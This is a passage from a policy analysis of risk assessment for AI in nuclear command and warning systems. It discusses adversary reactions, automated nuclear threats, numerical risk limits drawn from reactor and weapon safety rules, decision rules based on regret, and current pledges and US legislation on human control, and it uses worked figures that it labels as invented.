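Governments respond to each other's systems, whereas a pump behaves the same when engineers install a better backup. *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War* (Baum, 2018) uses alert levels to illustrate the difficulty. Keeping missiles ready to launch may deter a deliberate attack, which lowers both the rate of provocations and the chance that one leads to war. It may also make leaders quicker to believe a false alarm and act on it. A single policy thus changes all four inputs to Baum and colleagues' equation. An assessment of accidents alone would always favor the lowest alert level, because it leaves out the deterrence that a high alert is supposed to provide.

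The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* warns that AI able to track a rival's nuclear forces could erode the rival's confidence that it could retaliate after an attack. The rival might then build more weapons or strike first in a crisis. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects states that lack this confidence to take the greatest risks with AI. One country's tracking software might therefore lead another to automate its warning system, adding a danger that a fault or event tree of the first country's own system would miss.

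Horowitz doubts that tracking mobile launchers and submarines will work well enough to disarm a country, because the launchers would move before a strike arrived and submarines are hard to follow. A government that fears being disarmed might react anyway.

Leaders may also take more risks when their own side's systems improve. If AI halves the chance that a crisis produces a mistaken launch, but leaders who feel safer enter twice as many crises, the yearly risk is unchanged. The evidence that leaders would become overconfident in this way is indirect. Horowitz cites studies in which overconfident chief executives were more willing to take risks on new technology, but also notes that militaries tend to be cautious about new systems and want to keep control of their weapons.

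Game theory models such choices by treating each side's decision as a response to what it expects the other to do. The National Academies caution that the results are only as good as the analyst's knowledge of what the adversary knows, wants and has. Adversarial risk analysis makes the analyst's uncertainty explicit by assigning probabilities to the opponent's goals, resources and beliefs. The analyst then works out what the opponent would do in each case and combines the results into a probability for each possible action.

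The invented figures below show what this exercise might produce for a country whose AI would lower the total risk from 100 to 80 mistaken launches per million years if its rival did nothing.

| Rival's reaction | Probability | Launches per million years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 80 |
| Adopts similar AI | 30% | 100 |
| Puts its forces on higher alert | 10% | 240 |

The average is 102, slightly worse than having no AI. An ordinary event tree would have shown a 20 percent improvement.

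The National Academies expect the method to work best when there are few actors, as in a nuclear rivalry. But it requires a lot of computation, and analysts have applied it directly in few complex settings. Researchers used a related model to simulate three years of moves in the Philippine government's conflict with an armed group and compared the results with what had happened, but nobody can make a similar comparison for a nuclear exchange.

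### States that might want the risk

Risk assessment usually assumes that everyone wants fewer accidents, but a state that relies on threats may want its rivals to fear an accident. A threat of nuclear war against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. The strategist Thomas Schelling's answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a leader creates a situation that could slip out of control rather than promising to start a war.

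Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, warn that a state could use automated launch to make its threats more credible. It might invade a neighbor and announce that a computer will launch nuclear weapons if anyone intervenes. The Soviet Union's Dead Hand was partly automated, but its purpose was to guarantee retaliation if the leadership had been killed.

The evidence comes from three experiments in Britain, reported in *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026). Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened to use nuclear weapons if NATO attacked its forces there. In one version, Vladimir Putin kept control of the decision to launch, and in the other, an AI system would launch automatically.

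In a survey of 800 members of the public, automation raised the perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat by 12 percentage points and the perceived chance of an accidental launch by 13 points. The share who strongly opposed defying Russia rose from 10.9 to 20 percent. In a second survey of about 1,060 people, which used milder wording, automation again made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

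The results from 117 members of Parliament were different. Support for defying Russia was about nine points lower when the threat was automated, but the members put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent in both versions and did not see accidents as significantly more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members were less sure of their estimates when a machine was in control, or thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters. Their August article reports simply that automated threats were more credible and more effective, but the experimental results were more mixed.

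In the automated version, intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was switched on, but a real government might suspect a bluff. The experiments also measured only how targets react. They didn't test whether any leader would build such a system, though they do show that the incentive to build one is plausible.

A simple inequality shows what this does to an accident model. A leader gains from automation if

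D × V > q × C

where D is the increase in the chance that the rival backs down, V is the value of winning the crisis, q is the added chance of nuclear war and C is the cost of that war. Suppose D is 0.1 and the leader considers war 1,000 times as bad as winning is good. Automation is then attractive whenever q is below one in 10,000. At one in 1,000, the leader refuses. If engineers improve the system to one in 20,000, the leader adopts it, and the added risk in a crisis rises from zero to one in 20,000. An assessment of the machine alone would record a twentyfold improvement.

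Automation would also remove the branch of the tree in which leaders decide not to launch. In case A of the worked example, leaders launch on one unexplained alarm in a hundred. If every such alarm triggered a launch automatically, the risk would be 100 times as high while the system was on.

Analysts can answer part of this objection by building a separate tree for each policy a government might adopt. They can then use each tree to estimate the accident risk under that policy, and leave the likelihood of its adoption to strategic analysis.

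### Conditions that change faster than the data

Barrett and colleagues assumed that false alarms still occurred at the rates NORAD recorded between 1977 and 1983. Baum, a co-author of that model, later noted that better technology might have lowered those rates. The political setting has also changed. Schwartz and Horowitz report that the New START arms control treaty has expired and that China is on course to expand its arsenal from roughly 600 warheads to about 1,500 by 2035. A model of the United States and Russia covers only one of the 36 possible pairs of nuclear-armed states, although many of those pairs have no quarrel.

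Serious alarms are too rare for analysts to re-estimate their rate each time the system changes. An analyst needs about 96 events to estimate a constant rate to within 20 percent, with 95 percent confidence. At NORAD's rate of six second-level alarms in seven years, 96 alarms would take about 112 years. If the military replaced its AI model every two years, fewer than two such alarms would occur, on average, while each version was in service.

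The people who use the model change too. Horowitz describes a cycle in which users trust a new technology too much, then too little after it disappoints them, and finally about the right amount. Some technologies skip the cycle, and he presents it as a theory rather than a finding about nuclear forces. If the theory holds, a miss rate measured among operators in the first year may no longer be accurate by the fifth, even if the software hasn't changed.

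Analysts can partly compensate by tracking events that happen often. At the 1983 rate of 255 first-level alarms a year, two years of records would be enough to estimate the rate to within about 9 percent. A sudden change in the rate would show that the old estimates need revision, but not how leaders would respond to a serious alarm. Crises are too rare to track this way, so analysts who model them have to judge whether the next decade will resemble the past.

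### Safety or luck?

No nuclear weapon has detonated by accident or been launched by mistake. According to Rowan, a former Air Force chief of staff put the possibility of an unauthorized missile launch "as close to zero as anything I can imagine". Former defense secretaries Robert McNamara and William Perry have instead stressed the role of luck.

Some people see the record as evidence of safety because every false alarm ended without a launch. On this view, safeguards are supposed to stop errors, and each alarm that operators dismissed was a successful test of them. People also added protection beyond the safeguards. Rowan observes that in every close call so far, individuals resisted launching, sometimes against procedure.

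Those who credit luck reply that a disaster needs several conditions to coincide, so a dangerous system would also produce a long run of near misses. Perrow draws a comparison with the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. The US government later counted 17 releases in 20 years at American plants that could have been as deadly, but each lacked some other condition, such as a large population nearby. Seventeen releases without a catastrophe would still be consistent with a one-in-six chance of catastrophe each time.

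The same incident often supports both optimistic and pessimistic readings of nuclear safety. In 1961 a bomber broke apart over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. On one of them, three of the four safety switches failed and the fourth prevented a detonation. Optimists can point out that the designers provided four switches, while pessimists can point out that one accident defeated three of them, which looks like common-cause failure.

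Specialists disagree about how close past incidents came to nuclear war. Baum reports that Patricia Lewis and colleagues judged in 2014 that many came fairly close, while Bruno Tertrais disagreed in 2017. Lundgren put the chance of nuclear war during the Cold War at 61 percent. The fact that none occurred does not refute that estimate, which left a 39 percent chance of avoiding one.

Crises provide even less evidence than alarms. Steward's *Assessing The Uncertainty Of Nuclear Deterrence* counts only three in which nuclear war was a credible prospect: Cuba in 1962, the Yom Kippur War in 1973 and the Kargil War between India and Pakistan in 1999. None led to nuclear war, but three cases are too few to rule out, at the 95 percent confidence level, a chance of nuclear war as high as 63 percent per crisis.

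The historical record is also a problem because only survivors can compile it. The chance of 80 years without nuclear war is 92 percent if the yearly risk is 0.1 percent and 20 percent if it is 2 percent, so an uneventful record favors the lower risk by 4.6 to 1. But if a war would leave nobody to study the question, anyone who looked would find an uneventful record at either level of risk. On one way of reasoning, the record is then no evidence about which level is right. If half of all possible wars would leave analysts behind, the ratio on that reasoning is 2.9 to 1.

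Philosophers disagree about whether this correction is valid, and a limited nuclear war would probably leave many survivors to record it. The correction therefore justifies treating the record with caution, but not ignoring it. Analysts can learn more by asking what stopped each incident from escalating. An incident stopped by a designed check is evidence for that check, but analysts should not credit the design when an officer broke the rules or the weather happened to be right.

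### Secret systems and secret assessments

Outsiders do not know how the systems work in detail, how often they fail or how crews perform. They also learn about near misses late. Sagan found many of his cases in declassified archives, so the public list of near misses is probably least complete for recent years, when AI would matter most.

The US military uses fault trees and PRA in its own Inadvertent Launch Analyses to examine how equipment failures and human errors could combine to launch a weapon. It examines deliberate misuse in its Unauthorized Launch Analyses. Both cover command and control as well as the missile and warhead, and analysts update them when a weapon system changes. But Rowan found no public description of how officials use the results or what standard they apply.

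The laboratories and departments that build, maintain and deploy American nuclear weapons also assess the weapons' safety each year, so they have an interest in what the assessments find. Sagan adds that the strict discipline and isolation of military life can encourage excessive loyalty, disdain for outside expertise and sometimes cover-ups.

A published example shows what a classified assessment might contain. In a 1998 article on a procedure for a Navy operator, Niles Welch put the chance of an error in one step at one in a million because the operator was well trained. Rowan points out that Welch gave no evidence for this figure, which is a thousand times lower than SPAR-H's starting value for a simple action. Readers could challenge the figure because it was published, which they could not do with a similar one in a classified fault tree.

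There is good reason to keep these assessments secret, since a list of the smallest combinations of failures that could cause a launch would also help a saboteur. Review by independent experts with security clearances can partly make up for the lack of public scrutiny. Rowan reports that the Defense Science Board and the JASON group of scientific advisers review American safety assessments, and that officials sometimes act on their comments. The public still has to trust the reviewers, and other nuclear states may use less rigorous methods.

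Governments could release some information at lower risk, such as yearly counts of conferences like those NORAD once published. Current counts, delayed if necessary, would let outsiders check whether alarms had become more or less common since AI was introduced. The counts would not show how convincing the alarms were, which only people with access to the classified records could judge.

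## How low would the risk have to be?

An assessor can reject a design only if someone has set a risk threshold, a maximum probability of an accident. Saltini and Pan propose a two-part threshold. Nuclear-armed states would first agree that AI in nuclear command should not increase the risk that anyone uses nuclear weapons. They would then turn that goal into measurable limits, such as keeping the risk of an accidental launch below one in 10 million per year. Saltini and Pan offer that number as an example and do not derive it. They count a launch that leaders order because of a false warning as accidental, since their event tree runs from invented threat data to strike recommendations.

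The limit would apply to the whole command system, whatever technology it uses. A state whose total risk exceeded the limit would have to remove the most dangerous uses of AI or strengthen its safeguards, but it could choose how. The NRC explains rules of this kind with the example of a parachute that must open above 5,000 feet, whether the skydiver pulls a cord or relies on an automatic device. Saltini and Pan prefer such a rule to a pledge of human control, because a system with people in the loop can still be dangerous. They would also keep defense in depth, because PRA handles human and organizational failures poorly.

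Saltini and Pan admit that countries may find they cannot quantify the risk with confidence, or that the lowest probability they can reasonably achieve is still too high. They think the attempt would be worthwhile even then, because it would show that a pledge of human control is not enough. But a failure to quantify the risk would also undermine their limit, since nobody could tell whether a state had met it. They object that pledges of human control are hard to verify, but a rival could not check a launch probability calculated from secret data either.

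### Limits already in use

The NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, describes how the agency chose an acceptable level of reactor risk. The agency's 1986 policy compares the risk from a plant with the risks people already face. For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. The same percentage applies to cancer deaths within ten miles.

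The 1983 version of the policy limited the accidents themselves to one core melt per 10,000 reactor-years. The 1986 version dropped that limit, but the NRC (1997) used the same figure for core damage in draft guidance, along with one per 100,000 reactor-years for a large early release of radioactive material.

Saltini and Pan cite a stricter benchmark from 1986 of one large radioactive release per million reactor-years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had only proposed that figure for further study, and it later noted that its staff had been unable to develop it as framed (NRC 1998). The reactor precedent closest to Saltini and Pan's number is therefore weaker than they suggest.

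The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* confirms two limits on the probability of a warhead's premature nuclear detonation. In normal conditions, before the weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the limit is one in a billion per weapon lifetime. In an accident such as a plane crash, it is one in a million. Rowan points out, in a chapter of Ahn and colleagues, that the accident limit doesn't account for how often accidents happen. A force with ten serious accidents a year could meet it and still run a yearly risk of one in 100,000.

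The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2023) adds limits for missiles.

| Event | Limit | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor core damage | 1 in 10,000 | per reactor-year |
| Large early release from a reactor | 1 in 100,000 | per reactor-year |
| Warhead detonates in normal conditions | 1 in 1 billion | per weapon lifetime |
| Warhead detonates in an accident | 1 in 1 million | per accident |
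| Missile's motor ignites by accident | 1 in 10 million | per missile, over the system's lifetime |
| Faults cause a programmed launch of a ground-based missile | 1 in 1 trillion | per missile, over the system's lifetime |
| Saltini and Pan's example | 1 in 10 million | per year |

Comparing these numbers requires putting them in the same units. For a hypothetical stockpile of 3,000 weapons that each last 30 years, the one-in-a-billion limit allows up to one accidental detonation in 10 million years, the same rate as in Saltini and Pan's example. For 400 missiles in service for 50 years, the limit on programmed launches allows less than one such launch in 100 billion years.

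None of the military limits in the table covers an inadvertent launch, because in that case the weapons work as intended. The Air Force's table includes authorization, the step that unlocks a weapon for use, but its entry is "not applicable" where the other steps list a failure to limit. So inadvertent launch, the accident that AI in warning and intelligence is most likely to affect, has no public numerical limit.

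The warhead limits also do not show that warning systems can achieve a similar number. Weapon designers reach one in a billion through the weapon's design, not by testing billions of weapons. They put the critical parts behind a barrier with a switch, called a stronglink, that opens only to a unique pattern of pulses. Another part, the weaklink, fails early in a fire and leaves the weapon unable to detonate. Software that interprets warnings cannot be built to respond only to one prearranged pattern, because nobody knows exactly what an attack will look like.

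### An absolute limit or a no-increase rule?

Barrett and colleagues' median estimates of the risk of an inadvertent launch by the United States or Russia are 30,000 and 90,000 times Saltini and Pan's limit. Even the low end of their wider range is 100 times the limit. If these estimates are even roughly right, the risk from the existing system already exceeds the limit without AI.

Better software would not close a gap that large. The safest arrangement in Barrett and colleagues' results, in which leaders believe warnings only in a crisis and both countries keep their submarines far away, still has a median risk 3,000 times the limit. A firm policy of waiting for a nuclear detonation to confirm an attack before launching might meet the limit, but that is a strategic choice a government could make with or without AI.

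A limit could instead apply only to launches that AI causes, or a rule could forbid any increase in the total. The invented cases from the worked example show how much the choice matters. A limit of one in 10 million per year is 0.1 launches per million years.

| Design | Launches per million years | At most 0.1 in total? | At most 0.1 caused by AI? | No increase in the total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
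| No AI | 100 | fails | passes | passes |
| Case A | 52.5, of which AI causes 2.5 | fails | fails | passes |
| Case B | 98, of which AI causes 48 | fails | fails | passes |
| Case B, but operators miss half the errors | 110, of which AI causes 60 | fails | fails | fails |

A strict limit on launches caused by AI would rule out case A, even though it nearly halves the total risk, and leave the more dangerous system without AI in place. The no-increase rule avoids that mistake but allows a dangerous design if the baseline is already dangerous. If the true baseline were Barrett and colleagues' 0.009 per year and AI lowered it to 0.0085, the design would pass, although the chance of a mistaken launch over the next 50 years would still be about one in three.

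A no-increase rule can also fail gradually. If each of ten updates raised the risk by 2 percent, too little for any assessment to detect, the combined increase would be 22 percent. Evaluators would need to compare every version with the original system as well as with the one before it.

The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, which covers changes to licensed plants, combines the approaches. Reviewers consider the plant's existing risk and the change in risk. They may accept small increases that fit the safety goals, but they also check whether the change weakens defenses against common-cause failure or adds a new shared cause of failure. Case B, which passes the no-increase rule by 2 percent, would fail this last check if one model processed both sensor feeds.

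This combination suits nuclear command better than any single limit in the table. A state whose baseline risk far exceeds any defensible limit should not be allowed to increase it even slightly. It could adopt AI that substantially lowers the risk without linking previously independent safeguards. The absolute limit would remain a long-term target for the whole system.

### What the limit counts

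Saltini and Pan want a uniform benchmark for states' command systems. If each of the nine nuclear-armed states had a risk of one in 10 million per year, the global risk would be up to nine in 10 million per year, or about one launch in 1.1 million years. To keep the global risk below one in 10 million per year, each state would have to stay below one in 90 million. Barrett and colleagues' estimates cover two countries together, so an analyst should compare them with twice the limit for one state.

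Applying the same limit to each component separately would allow far more risk. If each of the 250 systems in American nuclear command could add a one-in-10-million chance of a launch per year, together they could add an average of one launch every 40,000 years. Reactor regulators faced a similar problem, and in 1985 the NRC's outside advisers on reactor safety supported a principle that no single issue or accident should account for more than about 10 percent of a numerical objective. Under that principle, all false tracks from AI together might be allowed to add a one-in-100-million chance per year.

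The launch risk a component adds, however, depends on the system around it. In the worked example, the same AI adds about 19 times as much risk in case B as in case A. A component's risk allowance therefore has to specify the surrounding system, and evaluators have to recalculate the risk when that system changes.

Officials must also decide which estimate has to meet the limit. The NRC uses the mean for its safety goals but expects analysts to examine the uncertainty too. Suppose the middle estimate for a command system is one in 50 million per year, and the analyst is 90 percent sure that it is within a factor of 30 of the truth. If the distribution is lognormal, the mean is about one in 6 million, which exceeds the limit even though the middle estimate meets it. To be 95 percent sure of meeting the limit, the analyst would need a middle estimate of one in 300 million. Saltini and Pan want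 the risk "securely below" the threshold but don't say how sure a government must be.

### From deaths to a tolerable probability

The harm from an accident should affect how rare it has to be. If a mistaken launch would kill N people on average, and society will tolerate D expected deaths per year from this cause, then the highest tolerable yearly probability is

p = D / Nᵃ

With a = 1, one accident that kills a million people counts the same as a million accidents that each kill one. A larger a gives more weight to accidents that kill many people. In 1980 the NRC's advisers proposed a coefficient of 1.2 for early deaths in reactor accidents, which the table uses as an exponent. The table also sets D at ten, an invented figure, measured in weighted deaths when a = 1.2.

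| Deaths from a mistaken launch | Tolerable yearly probability, a = 1 | Tolerable yearly probability, a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1.6 million |
| 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 400 million |
| 5 billion | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 44 billion |

Saltini and Pan's limit is in the middle row of the table. The other assumptions in the table make the tolerable probability up to 100 times higher or about 4,400 times lower. Hellman would accept a yearly risk of one in 100 million for the failure of deterrence as a whole, which is a tenth of Saltini and Pan's limit. Anyone who also counts the future people whose births a war could prevent would want an even lower limit.

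The reactor rule on individual risk leads to a looser limit. An American's ordinary risk of accidental death is roughly five in 10,000 per year, and 0.1 percent of that is five in 10 million. For a war that would kill half the population, the tolerable probability is one in a million per year. This rule protects each person equally well but gives no extra weight to so many people dying at once.

The 1980 proposal also called for keeping risk as low as reasonably achievable, even after its limits were met, and suggested spending up to $5 million for each weighted early death averted. For a launch that would kill 100 million people, a risk of one in 10 million per year equals about 400 weighted deaths a year, so eliminating that risk would justify spending about $2 billion a year in 1980 dollars. The principle comes from radiation protection, but *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*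 (Zhang, 2026) reports that the NRC plans to propose removing the requirement to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable", after an executive order criticized the scientific model behind its rules.

### Who may accept the risk?

Reactor risk limits mostly concern people who live near the plant, in the country whose government regulates it. These people can vote and get electricity from the plant. The NRC's goals compare the risks of nuclear power with those of other ways of generating electricity. A mistaken launch would kill mainly people in other countries, who have no vote on the command system. Some live in countries that rely on a rival's nuclear arsenal, and many live in countries that have no nuclear weapons and may see no benefit from other countries' weapons.

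Saltini and Pan propose that the United States and China reach a preliminary agreement and then bring in other states, nuclear and non-nuclear, through existing forums. This order is practical because the nuclear states control the systems, but it also means that most of the people at risk would join the discussion only after two governments had settled on a number.

A no-increase rule is easier to justify to the people a state endangers than an absolute limit, because a state that follows it adds nothing to the danger it already imposes on them. But the total risk can fall while the risk to one country rises. Suppose American software cuts mistaken launches against Russia from 90 to 50 per million years and raises those against China from 10 to 30. The total falls from 100 to 80, but the risk to China triples. A fair rule would forbid an increase for any country, though it would still leave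 open what entitles a state to impose the original risk.

Governments have seldom asked outsiders how low the risk should be. According to the journalist Eric Schlosser, an Army office used the frequency of American natural disasters in 1955 to decide what risk of an accidental detonation was acceptable. Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, revisited the question in a 1957 report. Schlosser obtained that report only after a laborious freedom-of-information request, according to Hellman's account for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

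### Do national security claims weaken the limits?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and some AI safety organizations are taking over decisions about acceptable risk. No public body has agreed on risk thresholds for AI. Without them, they contend, developers cite an arms race with China and speculative existential dangers to justify rapid military adoption. General tests of a model's abilities then replace evidence that a system is safe for a particular military use. As a result, they argue, the armed forces adopt unreliable and easily attacked software, which weakens the national security that rapid adoption was meant to strengthen.

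Khlaaf and Myers West rely on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy, technical experts only quantify the risk, and society decides how much to tolerate. On this view, neither an AI developer nor the analyst who builds the fault tree should set the limit for nuclear command. Khlaaf and Myers West want civil society, legislatures and judicial bodies to help set it, and they want armed forces to keep their established safety standards in the meantime.

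Defenders of faster adoption can answer that if AI would prevent more mistaken launches than it causes, as in case A, a demanding standard could prolong a greater danger by delaying its use. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a benchmark, partly because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That is a good reason to model those failures separately, but a government choosing between two command systems still has to compare their total risks. The defenders would have to show that AI does prevent more mistaken launches than it causes, and citing China's progress doesn't show that a warning system makes fewer mistakes.

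The history is also less democratic than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest, because military officials and weapons laboratories worked out the early limits for warheads in secret. Khlaaf and Myers West's account fits reactor regulation fairly well. The NRC's advisers proposed an early safety criterion in response to questions from Congress, and the NRC tried out its goals for two years before adopting the final version.

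The published rules also do not show that anyone has loosened the limits on nuclear weapons themselves. The Department of the Air Force's manual requires equipment that interfaces with a critical function to meet the numerical limits, even if it is a specialized commercial product built into a larger certified assembly. Khlaaf and Myers West draw their military examples mainly from targeting and intelligence, where software faces no comparable numerical limits. Nuclear warning also lacks such limits, so officials could add AI there without breaking a published one.

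## How could the results guide decisions on where to use AI?

An official can decide well whether to approve an AI tool without a reliable estimate of the total risk of a mistaken launch, as long as they know which available design is safest and whether that changes within the plausible range of inputs. If the same design is safest across the whole range, uncertainty about the inputs does not affect the decision.

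Often no design is safest under every plausible set of inputs. An official can then compare designs by their regret, which is a design's risk minus the risk of the best available design under the same inputs. Choosing the design with the smallest maximum regret limits how much riskier the choice could be than the best alternative, and it does not require estimating how probable each set of inputs is. The result still depends on which designs and input ranges the analyst includes.

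Analysts can use the same comparison to decide which missing data are worth collecting, since a measurement helps only if some plausible result would change the choice. The three decisions below use invented figures, many from the worked example.

### Maintenance scheduling

Lin says predictive maintenance is an area where AI could improve efficiency and weapon safety. It is also the easiest of the three uses to assess, because equipment fails often enough to measure a change in the failure rate. Suppose the Air Force tries the software at half its sites, and each half would have had 100 failures a year under the old schedule. If the software halves failures, the sites using it would have about 50 in the first year and the others about 100, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

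The most important missing figure is how often a single wrong prediction leads crews to neglect a part and its backup at the same time, which a count of failures would not reveal. Suppose a part and its backup each fail independently with probability 0.01, so both fail once in 10,000 demands. The software halves each probability to 0.005, but 10 percent of the remaining failures come from a prediction error that affects both. By the beta-factor formula, both now fail about once in 1,900 demands, roughly five times as often as before, even though each part fails half as often. The software makes joint failure more likely whenever shared errors cause more than about 1.5 percent of each part's remaining failures, a share that a one-year trial could easily miss.

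The Air Force could avoid most of this problem by letting the software schedule repairs earlier than planned but never later. A wrong prediction that a part is healthy would then do little harm, however large the shared portion is. But crews would do some unnecessary work, and each repair is another chance to make a mistake, as at Three Mile Island. The software could also create a security risk. The Federation of American Scientists points out in its 2025 memo on risk assessment that even a model of aging warheads, which it considers a lower-risk use, could leak technical data about the weapons. A list of parts about to fail would be sensitive for similar reasons.

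### Merging warning data

For warning software, an assessor can compare at least three designs: one without AI, one in which a single model merges every feed, and one that uses AI on the satellite data while the radar sites keep their own software and displays. Suppose the merged design removes 50 percent of the baseline risk and the third design removes only 30 percent, because its AI has less data. Suppose also that operators in both AI designs miss 40 percent of the errors that reach them. The other inputs come from case B, except that the separate radar check has no shared cause of failure. The table gives launches per million years.

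| False AI tracks per year | No AI | One model merges all feeds | Radar check stays separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 60 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 98 | 80 |
| 2.5 | 100 | 290 | 120 |
| **Largest regret** | **40** | **190** | **20** |

No design is best in every row. The separate check is always close to the best, while the merged design can be much worse than having no AI.

The most important missing figure is the share of AI errors that also defeat the cross-check. At 0.5 false tracks a year, the merged design is the safest of the three if that share is below about 10 percent, and worse than having no AI if it is above about 21 percent. To measure a share near 20 percent to within five percentage points, evaluators would need about 250 errors, or about 125,000 realistic events at the example's rate of one error in 510 events. Engineers could learn something faster by planting faults,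 such as replaying a training tape, and checking whether both reports change, although this would test only the faults they think of.

Keeping the radar check separate is valuable in large part because it makes this measurement much less important. The separation works only if the radar staff still check their own data instead of the merged picture.

The official could also introduce the software in stages. For two years it would run alongside the existing system, with its alerts logged but hidden from the officers who assess attacks. With a separate radar check in place, the software lowers the total risk only if it produces fewer than 1.5 false tracks a year, or three in two years. The official could therefore reject it if it produced three or more during the trial. This rule would reject a system that averages 2.5 false tracks a year about 88 percent of the time, and would wrongly reject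 one that averages 0.5 about 8 percent of the time.

A two-year trial without a crisis would not show how the software performs in one, so the center would need to keep logging errors after approval and retain the right to withdraw the software. Withdrawal would be practical only if the old displays still worked and crews still practiced with them.

More time to decide reduces the risk under all three designs. If operators take 3.5 minutes on average to explain an alarm, as in Barrett and colleagues' model, two extra minutes would leave 44 percent fewer alarms unexplained, whether AI or a faulty chip caused them. Every risk in the table would fall by the same proportion. Governments can gain this time by moving submarines away from each other's coasts, or by dropping plans that require a prompt launch.

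### Drafting response options

A tool that drafts options for the president changes how leaders respond to the alarms that reach them, but it does not create false alarms. Leaders' response is the input to the risk assessment with the least evidence behind it.

In the worked example, leaders receive 0.01 unexplained false alarms per year and launch on 1 percent of them, so the baseline risk is 100 launches per million years. If the tool saves two minutes and procedures reserve that time for checking the alarm, the risk falls to 56. If the tool's drafts also make leaders more willing to act, the benefit disappears once they launch on more than 1.8 percent of these alarms. At 5 percent, the risk is 282. Over this range, the maximum regret is therefore 44 for leaving the tool out and 182 for using it.

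The missing figure is how much a polished list of options changes a leader's choice, and exercises cannot measure it precisely enough. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 1.8 percent in the share of participants who make a particular choice, experimenters would need about 3,600 participants in each group. Few people are comparable to a president in a nuclear crisis, and most of them have little time to take part.

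Evaluators can compare drafts by AI and by human staff on whether they contain factual errors, stay consistent when the options are reordered, and include the option of waiting for more evidence. The last check matters because commanders under pressure may receive algorithm-generated menus that neglect creative, human-centered solutions, as Kimball (2026) warns in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*.

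The most robust choice is to allow the tool in peacetime planning, where staff can spend days checking a draft, and keep it out of the conferences that assess an attack. Excluding it from those conferences probably sacrifices little benefit, since the president already has prepared strike options. The case for the tool is stronger in a crisis that lasts for days, when officials might want new non-nuclear options within hours. They could permit that use later if the tool's logged performance in peacetime planning is good.

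### What the pledges cover

Governments have so far concentrated on the launch decision. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States had made a broader commitment in 2022, quoted by the Arms Control Association, to keep human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" such decisions. The word "informing" extends this commitment to warning and intelligence, which the US-China statement does not cover. Russia declared in May 2026 that human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in its nuclear forces.

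All three tools described above could satisfy these pledges. A merged warning picture with a serious shared cause of failure would still leave the decision to a human, and even under the broader wording, one analyst glancing at the screen might count as human involvement. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls such statements a step in the right direction but wants much more done about the risk of false alarms from AI warning systems.

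Critics also doubt that the pledges address the main danger. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to delegate a launch to a machine, and that arms racing and miscalculation are more serious risks. A pledge is still an easy precaution against the temptation, described by Schwartz and Horowitz, to automate a threat to make it believable.

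The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23 on December 1, 2025. The nonbinding resolution urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that affirm human control over command systems containing AI and put that control into practice. Some officials from non-nuclear states fear that endorsing human control could legitimize human decisions to use nuclear weapons, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) report in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). A sentence on human control was dropped from an American-led declaration on military AI in 2023 after such objections.

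### American legislation

The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 made it US policy that AI must not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. In 2026, senators proposed going further, with differences in wording that matter for the three tools.

| Proposal | What AI could not do | Effect on the three tools |
|---|---|---|
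| Slotkin, March | execute a nuclear launch or detonation | none |
| Gillibrand, June | target or launch nuclear weapons | could bar drafts that select nuclear targets |
| Schiff, June | remove a human from actions critical to informing or executing the president's decisions | could bar warning software that replaces the people who check a feed |
| Senate committee, June | make any decision to initiate a launch or detonation | none, if humans decide |

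Sen. Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* would ban the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons and limit autonomous weapons. The defense secretary could waive the limits on autonomous weapons only by certifying that a system is no more likely than trained human operators to produce a result its commander did not intend. The waiver would not apply to nuclear launch. A similar test for attack warning would need to assess the AI and its operators together.

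Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's office described the broader ban in *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026). Sen. Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* focuses more on measurement. It would require realistic testing, a central repository of incidents and a new review whenever a system's algorithms change materially. Testers could also examine whether operators have enough time to reject a recommendation. But these requirements apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, so they probably wouldn't cover warning software and planning tools.

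The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defense bill on June 10. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft includes the launch ban and a repository for failures, unintended behavior and near misses, but no ban on AI in nuclear targeting. It would also make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for confirming that the systems the bill covers work in realistic conditions, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. The wording could change before it becomes law. On December 8, the committee released a negotiated text that draws on its bill and the one the House passed in July.

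### Proposals for reviews and safeguards

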